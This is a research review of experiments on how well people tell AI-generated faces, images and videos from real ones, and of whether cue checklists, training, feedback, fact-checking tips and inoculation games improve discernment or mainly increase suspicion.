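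Some signs were much more reliable than others. When people cited mismatched earrings as a reason for calling a face fake, they were right about eight times for every time they were wrong. The ratio was 5.2 for strange clothing fabric, 4.4 for asymmetric glasses and 2.1 for colours that bled in from the background. People most often cited accessories that made no sense, but they were wrong almost as often as they were right when they did so.

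These figures resemble likelihood ratios because real and fake faces were equally common, but they leave out cases where someone noticed a sign and still called the face real.

Anyone can compare two earrings, but deciding whether a hat or a necklace "makes sense" takes the judgement that the list is supposed to improve. The list also gave all ten signs equal prominence, so readers could not learn from it that one sign was far more useful than another.

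The weakness of the good signs is that many faces do not show them. People with the advice used the four best in only 27% of their responses. If the person pictured wears no earrings or glasses, the viewer has nothing to compare, and a forger can edit out a mismatch or choose another image. Bray and colleagues suggest testing a shorter list, or one with signs that a picture is real, such as a brand logo or an object partly covering the face, which their generator could not easily produce.

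Somoray and colleagues' review cites several studies in which imperfections in authentic videos, such as uneven lighting and unusual framing, led viewers to call them fake. A visible flaw is therefore weak evidence of a deepfake unless cameras and editors rarely produce it.

To study how different cues relate to accuracy and calibration, Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, showed each of 195 young adults two real and two fake videos of public figures. After judging each video, participants rated their confidence and ticked the cues they had used. They were right about 79% of the real videos and 72% of the fakes, but equally confident about both, so their expected calibration error was higher for fakes (0.32 compared with 0.24).

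People who ticked facial appearance judged 84% of the fakes correctly. Those who ticked production quality judged only 48% of the fakes and 41% of the real videos correctly. Their confidence matched their accuracy less well on fakes than on real videos. These results fit the review's finding that ordinary flaws mislead viewers.

But Chen and Goh's participants chose which cues to use. They may have turned to production quality when they could find no better cue, in which case the difficulty of the video would explain both their choice of cue and their wrong verdict. They may also have ticked cues afterwards to justify a verdict they had reached by instinct. And because they ticked visual, audio and knowledge cues together in about 80% of their verdicts on fakes, the figures for one cue partly reflect the others. Using all three kinds did not significantly improve accuracy on fakes.

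### Newer fakes

The deepfakes in the older video experiments altered the face of a real actor, and StyleGAN2 produced portraits. Current systems can generate whole scenes from a written description. Tips about beards or earrings don't help people judge a video of a melting glacier.

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults on silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Without tips, participants were right 62.5% of the time, with a d′ of 0.66 and a c of 0.02. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 viewers 18 real clips and 18 made with Veo 3 and two other systems. The viewers were right 60% of the time and often mistook real nature footage for AI.

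These scores are no lower than those from 2021 and 2023, but the videos, participants and instructions all differed, so the scores don't show that the task has stayed equally hard. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) allows a fairer comparison, because the same 20 reviewers judged videos from several generators in mixed order. They recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators, 52.9% from closed-source ones and 40.7% from Seedance 2.0. They also labelled 22.8% of the real videos as generated. Since the reviewers did not know which generator had made a video, the lower detection rates probably reflect better fakes rather than a change in how readily reviewers called a video fake.

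Fakes are even harder to spot when someone has picked out the most convincing ones. Bray and colleagues used unselected StyleGAN2 images, including those with obvious faults. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) carefully selected Midjourney images to go with real photographs. The 165 users were right only 54% of the time and improved little over repeated attempts. Anyone who wants to deceive people can also generate a hundred images and publish the best.

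Participants in the newer study by Xue and colleagues were less confident, at 63.7% certain on average, which was almost exactly what their accuracy warranted. But they could rate their certainty from 0% to 100%, whereas Köbis and colleagues' scale started at 50%, so the lower figure does not prove that people have become less confident.

The average also masks large overconfidence in some people and large underconfidence in others. The least accurate quarter were right 45% of the time but 62% certain, while the most accurate quarter were right 82% of the time but 67% certain. Luck exaggerates this contrast, because each person judged just 18 videos and some landed in the bottom quarter by chance. Even so, a list that made everyone ten points more confident would bring the best judges' confidence closer to their accuracy and move the worst judges' confidence further from it.

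An outdated list could also make people less accurate. If a new generator always draws matching earrings, mismatched earrings no longer help viewers spot its fakes. But some real people wear mismatched earrings, and a viewer who follows the old advice will keep mistaking their photos for fakes.

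## What do examples, practice and feedback add to a written list?

Readers can learn from a written list that generated people often have merged fingers, but they still have to work out what merged fingers look like and how often real photographs contain something similar. They also do not find out whether they are applying the list well. Trainers can fill these gaps with example pictures, real images for comparison, practice and feedback. People who get such training usually catch more fakes than people without it, but they also tend to become more suspicious, so their accuracy on real images improves little or falls. Feedback helps only in some tasks.

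### A half-hour session for intelligence analysts

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested one of the more thorough trainings. In a 30-minute session, an expert showed 50 generated images and seven real ones to 32 US government analysts. The expert explained five kinds of flaw, from distorted hands to impossible shadows, and warned against relying on any single cue. The real photographs had ordinary flaws, such as compression marks and poor focus, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is generated.

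Each analyst judged 40 images before the training session and another 40 after it, which gave 2,544 usable verdicts. A random half of the analysts saw image set A before the training and set B after it, and the others saw B first. Both trained and untrained analysts therefore judged each set, so the researchers could allow for one set being easier.

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose after training by 9 points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), and by 14.2 points on real images. Both figures overstate the benefit. Analysts who saw set A first improved by about one point between the two halves of the test, and those who saw set B first improved by about ten. The reported 9 points is the difference between these improvements. But both groups had the training, so the difference mainly reflects the fact that set A was easier, which meant one group moved on to harder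 images and the other to easier ones. If the sets had been equally hard, this calculation would have given a result near zero, however well the training worked. For portraits, it gives a rise of 39.8 points from 69.3%, which is impossible because accuracy would reach 109%.

Averaging the two improvements gives a better estimate of about 5.5 points (interval roughly 2 to 9), because the difference in difficulty cancels out. The same method gives a gain of about 8 points on generated images (roughly 3 to 13) and 3 points on real ones (roughly −4 to 10). So the training helped analysts catch fakes, but it may not have improved their recognition of real photographs, which Kamali and colleagues present as the main gain.

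Their signal detection analysis avoids the problem by averaging over both orders. Discrimination (d′) rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). The threshold (c) fell by 0.12, a small shift towards suspicion that could be chance. Every trained verdict came after 40 rounds of practice, which may have helped. But the analysts got no feedback during those rounds, and Geissler and colleagues' control group did not improve just from doing a similar task.

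Analysts with no experience of digital forensics gained 9.2 points, those with less than a year 5.4, and those with more than a year 2.0. This pattern would fit if training mostly teaches cues that experts already know, though each group had only about ten people. The analysts' comments also became more specific. Before the session, they wrote comments like "fingers" or "something looks off", and afterwards one wrote "chair seats don't levitate, usually". The analysts rated their confidence in every verdict on a five-point scale, but Kamali and colleagues do not report those ratings.

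### Pictures of the flaws

The session combined pictures, explanations, real photographs and practice, so its results don't show which of them helped. Geissler and colleagues tested pictures separately. One group read five written hints, and another group of 183 people read the same hints, each with a fake image and a sentence pointing out the flaw. One image showed a saucer floating beneath a cup with no hand holding it.

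People who saw the pictures spotted 74.3% of the fakes, compared with 68.8% for people who read only the text and 61.3% for the control group. The 5.5-point difference between the picture and text-only groups has a margin of error of about ±4.4 points. But the picture group also recognised fewer of the real images than the text-only group, 80.0% compared with 83.0%. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a d′ (the ability to tell fakes from real images) of 1.49 with pictures and 1.44 with text only. The same calculation gives a c of +0.09 with pictures and +0.23 with text only, where a lower value means people were more willing to call an image fake. So compared with the text alone, the pictures may mostly have made people more suspicious.

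Geissler and colleagues' tests were inconclusive on whether their training made people more sceptical of real images, although they conclude that it did not. The picture group's accuracy on real images could have been anywhere from one point higher than the control group's to nine points lower. Two weeks later, the picture group's advantage on fakes had shrunk to about five points and was no longer significant.

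In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a five-minute training that combined pictures with feedback. Participants saw six generated faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and then judged ten faces, with feedback after each. They included ordinary viewers and "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The fakes came from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2.

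Ordinary viewers caught 31% of the fakes without training and 51% with it, but their false-alarm rate rose from about 46% to 51%, so the trained viewers did no better than guessing. Super-recognisers went from 41% to 64% with no rise in false alarms. The trained and untrained groups were different people in separate experiments, so other differences between them may have affected the results. The study did not measure confidence.

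### Real images for comparison

All the example pictures in these two trainings were fake, so people couldn't learn from them how often the same signs appear in real images.

In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) gave 237 people in the United States one of three kinds of training. One group studied flaws in generated faces, such as strange earrings and blotchy skin, but saw no real faces. Another saw real faces followed by a generated face with the same race and gender features, with no advice about flaws. The third did both. Everyone judged 32 faces before the training, 32 after the first session and 32 after the second. Half the faces were real each time.

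After the first session, participants caught 71.3% of the fakes, up from 52.0%, but recognised 59.2% of the real faces, down from 64%. The second session did not help them catch more fakes, and their accuracy on real faces fell to 56.8%. That drop was largest in the group that had studied only flaws, from 59% to 54%, and was only about one point in each of the groups that had seen real faces.

The contrast was sharper among people who had scored above the median before the training. At the start, they recognised more than 75% of the real faces, whichever training they later received. By the end, those who had studied only flaws recognised 53.7%, and those who had also seen real faces recognised 69.7%. Chen and colleagues think that seeing real faces protected people from calling everything fake. That is plausible, but the comparison was exploratory, and the group that saw real faces also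 had more training.

The table compares accuracy with and without training in the four studies, using the corrected estimates for Kamali's analysts. The changes in d′ and c for Geissler's and Chen's participants are rough calculations from group averages. The figures for real faces in Gray's study are calculated from the published d′ and c.

| Training | Fakes caught | Real images recognised | Change in d′ | Change in c |
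|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geissler, text only | 61% → 69% | 84% → 83% | +0.16 | −0.12 |
| Geissler, text and pictures | 61% → 74% | 84% → 80% | +0.21 | −0.26 |
| Kamali, expert session | 78% → 86% | 64% → 67% | +0.36 | −0.12 |
| Chen, one session, all groups | 52% → 71% | 64% → 59% | +0.39 | −0.32 |
| Gray, ordinary viewers | 31% → 51% | 54% → 49% | +0.42 | −0.35 |
| Gray, super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | 63% → 63% | +0.71 | −0.34 |

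In every row, people got better at telling fake images from real ones and became readier to call an image fake. Most of them had been too reluctant to do so, but calling more images fake could cancel the benefit where fakes are rare. If only one face in ten were fake, Chen's participants would have been right about 63% of the time before training and 60% after it.

Kamali's analysts are the only group in the table whose estimated accuracy on real images rose. They are also the only group whose training certainly included real photographs with misleading flaws. But all the analysts saw those photographs, so there is no comparison group that trained without them, and the estimated rise is small enough to be due to chance.

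Chen and colleagues also asked for confidence after every verdict, on a scale from 50% to 100%. On fakes, confidence rose from 77% to 86% over the two sessions. On real faces, it stayed at about 80%, although accuracy fell by seven points. These averages appear to cover only correct verdicts, so they cannot show how far confidence exceeded accuracy overall. In the group that did both kinds of training, confidence rose from 83.3% in the first session to 84.6% in the second, without a significant gain in accuracy. The study had no untrained group, so some of these changes may have come from practice.

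### Cues that people read backwards

Without training, Gray's ordinary viewers had a d′ of −0.49, which is worse than guessing. Generated faces looked more real to them than real ones did. In a separate experiment, people saw a real and a generated face side by side and had to pick the fake, so being more suspicious of every face could not help them. Untrained viewers were right 42% of the time and trained ones 48%. Reversing all the untrained viewers' answers would have made them right 58% of the time, so they were picking up a real difference between the faces but misreading it.

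Two newer programmes try to correct that misreading. One is DISCERN-AI, which Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham developed and describe in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*. The training takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). People learn that well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces are more likely to be generated and memorable ones more likely to be real. They also learn to look at image quality, since very polished pictures are more often fake, and to ignore smiles and smooth skin, which do not help. They then practise on examples.

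In four experiments by Seabrooke and colleagues, with 661 people in total, untrained participants did worse than chance at telling real faces from fakes, and trained participants did better than chance. The trained groups still did better than chance 20 days later, even after a shortened course. Hit rates rose and false alarms fell, so participants were not just becoming more suspicious. One reason may be that the course teaches signs of real faces as well as signs of fakes. But the experiments always combined instructions with practice, so they cannot show how much each contributed.

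The cues contain more information than people use. Computer models trained on the same cues reached 94% accuracy, better than the human trainees. In lens model terms, the cases were highly predictable from the cues, and the remaining errors came mostly from how people weighed the cues.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) directed people's attention to similar qualities without telling them how to use them. The Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) lists six: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training. Average accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have started at roughly chance or below. A separate group that took the test twice without training showed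 that practice alone did not explain the gain.

A Canadian team repeated the training online. Accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour, according to the University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*.

Dawel and colleagues also found that participants' confidence was appropriately calibrated only after the training. This is better than in Chen's study, where confidence on real faces held steady while accuracy fell. Dawel's result suggests that people can learn when to trust their judgments as they learn to make better ones.

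### Practice and feedback

Practice with feedback, which could correct misread cues by exposing mistakes, did not improve accuracy when Geissler and colleagues tested it without any advice. One group judged five real and five fake images and learned after each whether they were right. In the main test, they spotted 60.0% of the fakes, compared with 61.3% for the control group, and the two groups did equally well on real images. The feedback group had the highest average confidence of any group, at 74.2 out of 100 compared with 68.0 for the control group. That difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.092), but if it is real, the practice made people more confident without making them more accurate.

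A game did little better. Players saw the same hints and pictures as the picture group but had 30 seconds to find and click on each flaw. They later spotted 65.7% of the fakes, while people who had just read the explanations spotted 74.3%. This is probably because players who clicked in the wrong place were told only to try again, so some may never have seen the flaw.

Feedback worked better in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages and asked which passage in each pair came from a human author and which from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They taught no cues, and randomly assigned participants to learn the answer after each pair or only at the end.

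People with immediate feedback became more accurate and better calibrated. Each pair contained one human-written and one AI-written passage, so they could not have improved just by becoming more suspicious. Participants had started with false beliefs about AI text, including how rigid its style would be. Without feedback, they made the most errors when they felt most confident, and feedback largely removed this pattern. A teacher's certainty that a student has cheated is therefore especially dangerous if nobody has ever checked the teacher's guesses.

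Doctors did not benefit in the same way. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), 69 trainee general practitioners each diagnosed 12 written cases. After each case, a randomly chosen half saw the correct diagnosis next to their own. Both groups were right in a little over 40% of cases, and feedback did not significantly improve calibration.

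| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence (1 to 9) | 5.82 | 5.43 |
| Confidence when right | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Confidence when wrong | 5.30 | 5.11 |
| Difference between right and wrong | 1.19 | 0.79 |

The trainees who got feedback were less confident mainly in their correct diagnoses. Their confidence resolution (the last row) was lower, so their ratings were a poorer guide to which diagnoses needed a second opinion. Their average overconfidence was also somewhat lower, but not significantly. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their mistakes made the trainees more cautious about every case, including those they had solved.

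An earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues did find that feedback improved doctors' calibration. But its cases were easy, and Kuhn and colleagues point out that people who are nearly always right can become well calibrated by always giving high confidence ratings. Doctors who did this would have learned how accurate they were on average, but not how to recognise their errors.

The tasks differ in how much feedback on one item helps with the next. Milička's participants judged the same model's writing 17 times, so a lesson from one pair could apply to the next. Kuhn's trainees saw 12 different conditions, and learning that one patient had scarlet fever does not help diagnose another patient's back pain. Geissler's images came from several generators and had various flaws, and a bare "incorrect" did not tell people what they had missed. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has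 tested it by varying how similar the items are. If it is right, a reviewer of chatbot drafts would learn more from feedback on a series of invented quotations than from the same amount of feedback on a mixture of faults.

### New generators

Training is most useful if it also works on fakes that trainers have not seen. Chen and colleagues used only StyleGAN3 faces in their training but also tested people on StyleGAN2 faces, which earlier researchers had selected to be free of obvious flaws. Over the whole experiment, participants caught 78% of the StyleGAN3 faces and 51% of the StyleGAN2 faces. Chen and colleagues concluded that the skills had not transferred well.

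People started much lower on StyleGAN2 but still improved. Based on the published averages, they caught about 36% of those faces before the training and 59% after the first session, compared with about 68% and 84% for StyleGAN3. The improvement was similar for both generators when measured by d′, which accounts for the rise in false alarms and increased by roughly 0.4. The lessons therefore seem to have carried over, though the two generators are closely related and StyleGAN2 is the older one.

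None of these studies trained people on one kind of generator and tested them on a newer, different kind. Kamali's and Geissler's participants were tested mostly on new images, but these came from systems of the same period as their examples. Seabrooke and colleagues used only one generator, StyleGAN2. Dawel and colleagues argue that overall qualities such as symmetry may outlast visible flaws because these qualities come from biases inherent in generative AI. However, ANU says the team does not yet know whether the training works on faces from other generators.

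Research on passport fraud suggests that training does not always help. Criminals can blend two people's photographs so that both can use one passport. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment in which training helped people detect blended faces that still had blurred hair and jawlines. In another experiment, researchers removed those flaws and taught people subtler signs, such as unusually smooth skin, but the training had no effect.

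## Do fact-checking tips teach discernment or general suspicion?

Fact-checking tips seem to teach a little discernment and a little general suspicion. People who read them believe fewer false headlines, but often slightly fewer true ones too. In one comparison, advice to find out what other sources say worked better than advice to look for flaws in the story. However, searching can backfire when it turns up poor sources. Researchers disagree about whether games that teach the tricks of fake news improve people's judgement or only make them suspicious. They have rarely measured people's confidence.

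### Judging news without tips

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated the accuracy of true headlines and of headlines that fact-checkers had found false. Researchers usually measure discernment, which is the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news. Discernment was large, at 1.12 standard deviations. Among participants whose individual ratings were available, about 80% rated true news higher on average than false news.

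People are far better at telling true news from false than at detecting lies, where they barely beat guessing. Pfänder and Altay suggest that news offers better cues. False news tends to be more sensational and more politically slanted than true news, and the outlets people trust least publish more of it.

Pfänder and Altay found that participants erred more towards doubt than towards belief. They measured how far the average rating fell from the ideal, which was the top of the scale for true news and the bottom for false news. The error was 0.32 standard deviations larger for true news. A tip that only makes readers more doubtful would therefore help little, because it would reduce the smaller error and increase the larger one, and most of the news people see is true.

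However, this tendency to doubt may depend on which headlines researchers choose. Nearly all the studies took their false headlines from fact-checking websites. In three studies that collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, people were worse at telling true from false, and they were too credulous rather than too doubtful. A little more suspicion might therefore help people judge ordinary, fresh news.

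### Facebook's tips in the United States and India

In 2017, Facebook showed users in 14 countries a list called "Tips to Spot False News". One tip was to be sceptical of headlines, because shocking claims that sound unbelievable probably are. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess and colleagues, 2020) tested the ten American tips on 4,907 people in the United States. It also tested six tips in India, on 3,273 people online and 3,744 interviewed face to face in a largely rural area. In each country, a random half read the tips.

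The table shows the percentage of headlines that people rated "somewhat accurate" or "very accurate", without and with the tips. The value d′ measures how well people tell false headlines from true ones, and c measures how reluctant they are to call a headline false. Both are rough calculations from those percentages.

| | False headlines believed | Mainstream headlines believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
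| United States | 32% → 24% | 57% → 55% | 0.64 → 0.83 | −0.15 → −0.29 |
| United States, about three weeks later | 33% → 29% | 59% → 57% | 0.67 → 0.73 | −0.11 → −0.19 |
| India, online | 49% → 44% | 63% → 60% | 0.36 → 0.40 | +0.15 → +0.05 |
| India, face to face | 62%, no clear change | 72%, no clear change | 0.28 | +0.44 |

(One sentence in the article gives the American figures for mainstream news as the share who rated it inaccurate. This must be a slip, because the other results show that belief in mainstream news fell.)

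The American tips made readers better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, but also more likely to call any headline false. In the online Indian sample, discernment improved much less, and belief in mainstream news fell more than half as much as belief in false news.

Whether the tips do more good than harm depends on how much false news people see. In the American sample, the tips prevented about eight mistakes per hundred false headlines and caused about two per hundred mainstream ones. At those rates, they would prevent more mistakes than they caused only if more than about a fifth of the headlines people read were false, a far higher share than most Americans see.

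But among mainstream headlines, Americans lowered their ratings most for those that the control group already found implausible, including headlines from unfamiliar outlets. Guess and colleagues combined these results with records of which sites some participants visited. They estimated that with the tips, people would hold correct beliefs about 64.6% of the stories they read, up from 62.9%. The estimate showed a gain because Americans read mostly well-known outlets, where the tips seemed to do no harm. In the online Indian sample, the drop in ratings was unrelated to how plausible a headline seemed, so the tips apparently made those readers more suspicious in general.

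After about three weeks, the American readers' advantage in discernment had fallen to a third of its original size. The online Indian readers had no measurable advantage in the second survey, although fewer than half of the sample took part.

Many people may not have absorbed the tips. Only 66% of the Americans and 28% of the online Indian readers could correctly answer questions about what they had just read. Among the Americans who could, Guess and colleagues estimated that the effect on judgments of false headlines was about one and a half times as large as in the full American sample. The face-to-face participants, who had the headlines read aloud to them by interviewers, also had little practice at the task. Only 11% of them used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online sample.

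Tips have given mixed results elsewhere too. Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol (2026), in *Brief and Effective*, found that tips improved discernment in Slovakia by lowering trust in fake news about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. But *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* reports that American adults who read Facebook-style tips became more doubtful of both accurate and inaccurate cancer stories. Perhaps accurate reports of new treatments sound as surprising as false ones, so a warning about surprising claims would not help readers tell them apart.

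### Tips that encourage trust

If a list of faults makes people suspicious, adding signs of reliable news should offset the effect. Altay, De Angelis and Hoes tested this on 3,919 Americans in *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust* (2024). Each participant read tips that encouraged scepticism of false news, tips that encouraged trust in true news, a mixture of the two, or, in the control group, no tips.

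All three sets of tips improved discernment. The sceptical tips reduced belief in false news, the trusting tips increased belief in true news, and the mixture did both. The trusting tips also raised trust in traditional media.

Altay and colleagues also varied how much of the news was true. The sceptical and trusting tips worked best when half of it was true, and the mixture worked best when 75% was true, the most realistic proportion they tested. This favours giving a reviewer who sees mostly sound items a checklist that includes signs of soundness as well as signs of faults.

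However, Altay and colleagues describe the tips' effects as more alike than different, with very similar sizes for true and false news. So the wording of a list may matter less than the theory suggests.

### Looking at the page or leaving it

Most fact-checking advice is a list of cues to look for in the story or on the website. Librarians often teach a longer version called the CRAAP test, which stands for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. A student using it asks when the page was last updated, who wrote it, whether it cites evidence and why it exists.

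A website's owner supplies most of the answers to the checklist's questions. A lobbying group can add a recent date, a qualified author, footnotes and a respectable statement of purpose, so passing every check may show only that the group can build a good website.

Lateral reading is a procedure list that avoids this problem. The reader leaves the page to find out what other sources say about the organisation behind it. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) report in *Judging a text by its author* that researchers developed the method by watching professional fact-checkers. They describe it as judging a source mainly by what third parties say about it and mostly disregarding the content of the text.

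*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* describes an experiment with 1,336 participants that directly compared the two approaches. Some groups learned to look for cues in the content, such as unusual formatting. Others learned to consult outside sources through lateral reading or a reverse image search, which finds where else a picture has appeared. Other groups read general warnings about misinformation or learned how to correct people who share it.

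People who learned about content cues became more sceptical of true and false news alike. Those who learned to consult outside sources believed more of the true news and less of the false news. Every lesson, including the general warnings, improved people's knowledge of digital literacy, so a quiz on the material would have been a poor test of whether their judgement had improved.

Likelihood ratios may explain why some tips make readers doubt true and false stories alike. Odd formatting, for example, is common enough in honest news that it is only weak evidence of whether a story is true, so readers who look for it will find it in both. An independent account of the publisher can count for or against a story.

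The broader evidence supports this. Fendt and colleagues pooled 64 controlled studies of training in how to assess sources and found an average improvement of 0.42 standard deviations. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches they compared, and training worked better when learners used the open internet.

Results varied widely. Fendt and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17 standard deviations. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one programme in seven would make its students worse. The three approaches they compared with lateral reading were historical thinking, questions about a document's author and purpose, and the comparison of several documents. None of these was the CRAAP test, so the case against CRAAP is partly indirect. It rests on the poor results for content cues and the good results for lateral reading,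 not on a large trial comparing the two.

### When a search makes false news more believable

Procedure lists can also mislead people. *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* describes a series of experiments in which people judged news in real time. They judged stories better when they could see the full article instead of only the headline and opening, and when they knew the source. But encouraging them to search online increased their belief in both true and false stories.

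In their full 2024 account of this research, Aslett and colleagues reported that the effect was concentrated among people whose search engine returned low-quality results. They call the underlying problem a data void, meaning a topic on which a search finds mostly unreliable sources that support the false claim.

Suppose a website invents a story about a poisoned reservoir. A reader searches for the headline and finds the same story on three more sites. If no reliable outlet has covered it, she may find nothing that contradicts it. The three sites may all have copied the first one, but she sees them as independent confirmations. Kahneman and Tversky's participants trusted overlapping test scores in the same way.

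This is consistent with the good results for lateral reading, because being told to search is different from learning how to search. A reader who uses lateral reading would look up the website rather than the story, because reliable sources may have described the site even if they have never mentioned the reservoir. She would also judge the sites in her search results before counting them as support. A rater who uses a search engine to check an AI's claims needs the same habits.

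### The dispute over inoculation games

Some researchers teach cues through games instead of lists. In Bad News, which more than a million people have played, the player spreads misinformation to win followers and learns six techniques, including emotional language, fake accounts and conspiracy theories. The developers call this inoculation, because a weak dose of misinformation is supposed to protect the player against stronger doses later.

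In early experiments, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing Bad News than before. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. They used the area under the curve, which measures how well players tell true news from fake separately from how suspicious they are of news in general.

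Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played the games and by 0.09 in the control groups, who played Tetris or did nothing. The difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. But players became more willing to call headlines false, by 0.57 standard deviations compared with 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference.

Ratings fell more for fake headlines than for real ones, which the original researchers took as a sign of better judgement. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that greater suspicion alone can have the same effect. A reader with a d′ of 1 might believe 93% of true headlines and 69% of false ones. If she becomes more suspicious but no better at telling them apart, her d′ stays at 1, but she might now believe 84% and 50%. Her belief in false headlines would then have fallen by 19 points and her belief in true ones by only nine, widening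 the gap between them from 24 points to 34.

This objection is less serious for the American test of Facebook's tips, where the gap between ratings of true and false headlines grew from 25 points to 31. The control group already leaned towards calling headlines false, so more suspicion alone would have slightly narrowed the gap.

The choice of headlines can also make results misleading. In the first test of Bad News, players rated the true headlines near the top of the scale before the game, because the news had received wide coverage. Greater suspicion could therefore do little to lower those ratings, while ratings of the headlines the researchers invented could fall much further.

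An Indian experiment by Iyengar and colleagues, with 1,002 people, seemed to be an exception. The reanalysis found that discrimination rose by 0.45 standard deviations after Bad News. But everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) repeated the test with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Suspicion did not change significantly either.

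That test was small. Each person judged only two true and six false headlines at a time, and the researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game may fail because it gives players little practice in recognising true news, because respectable newspapers use some of the same techniques, and because people may judge news better by intuition than by explicit rules.

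Seabrooke and colleagues also dismiss a more favourable result. Among 516 Swedish school students, the area under the curve rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after the game. They describe this as a negligible effect of 0.06 standard deviations, but that looks too low. The rise would be nearly 0.2 standard deviations if the students' scores varied as much as those of the Indian participants. The Swedish experiment had no control group, though, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

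The games' developers and their colleagues have replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covers 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination and did not make people more suspicious overall.

In a newsletter article, *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford weighs the two sides and writes that the reply moved him back towards thinking inoculation is effective. He still has a doubt, because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as fake headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, more experiments like them would not remove it. Stafford also cites independent evidence from *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions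 but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024). That study tested media literacy tips and similar measures, not the games, so its results bear more directly on lists.

A third analysis supports the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pools individual ratings by 30,530 people in 30 experiments. Media literacy training and inoculation made people more inclined to call news false but no better at telling true news from false. Paying people for correct answers made them better at this without making them more suspicious, which suggests that some readers already have the skill but don't usually make the effort. Reminders to think about accuracy had no clear effect on discrimination or suspicion, so tips that work probably do more than remind people to pay attention.

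Some of these conclusions rest on little data. According to the supplement to that analysis, its main comparison included 5,015 people with media literacy training but only 729 with inoculation and 57 with feedback. The researchers also lost about 28% of participants when they converted rating scales into simpler categories.

The two sides are closer on discrimination than their papers' titles suggest. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's estimate of 0.08 has a margin of error of about ±0.3, so it is compatible with a modest benefit or none. Their results on suspicion are harder to reconcile, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a clear increase and Simchon and colleagues found none. The choice of experiments probably contributes to this difference, because Simchon and colleagues' reply includes many more studies and covers videos as well as games.

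Higher estimates for media literacy training need similar care. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, which pools 49 studies with 81,155 people, gives an average improvement of 0.76 standard deviations in discernment but a reduction of only 0.27 in belief in misinformation. It includes courses with several sessions, which worked better than single sessions. But if the studies measured discernment by subtracting average ratings, as is common, some of the improvement could come from a change in suspicion.

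Feedback exercises may limit how much the games raise suspicion. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, who include the developers of Bad News, acknowledge in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2024) that such games may affect how people judge real news. In one of the paper's experiments, with 2,558 people, suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations after the game alone and by 0.16 when players also did feedback exercises, according to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary. Discrimination improved by only 0.06 with the exercises and did not improve without them.

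### What happens to confidence

Playing Bad News also makes people more confident. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, had 196 people judge 18 fake headlines before and after playing either Bad News or a control game. Compared with the control group, Bad News players became better at spotting misinformation techniques and more confident in their judgements. The researchers reported that confidence rose only among people whose ratings had moved in the correct direction.

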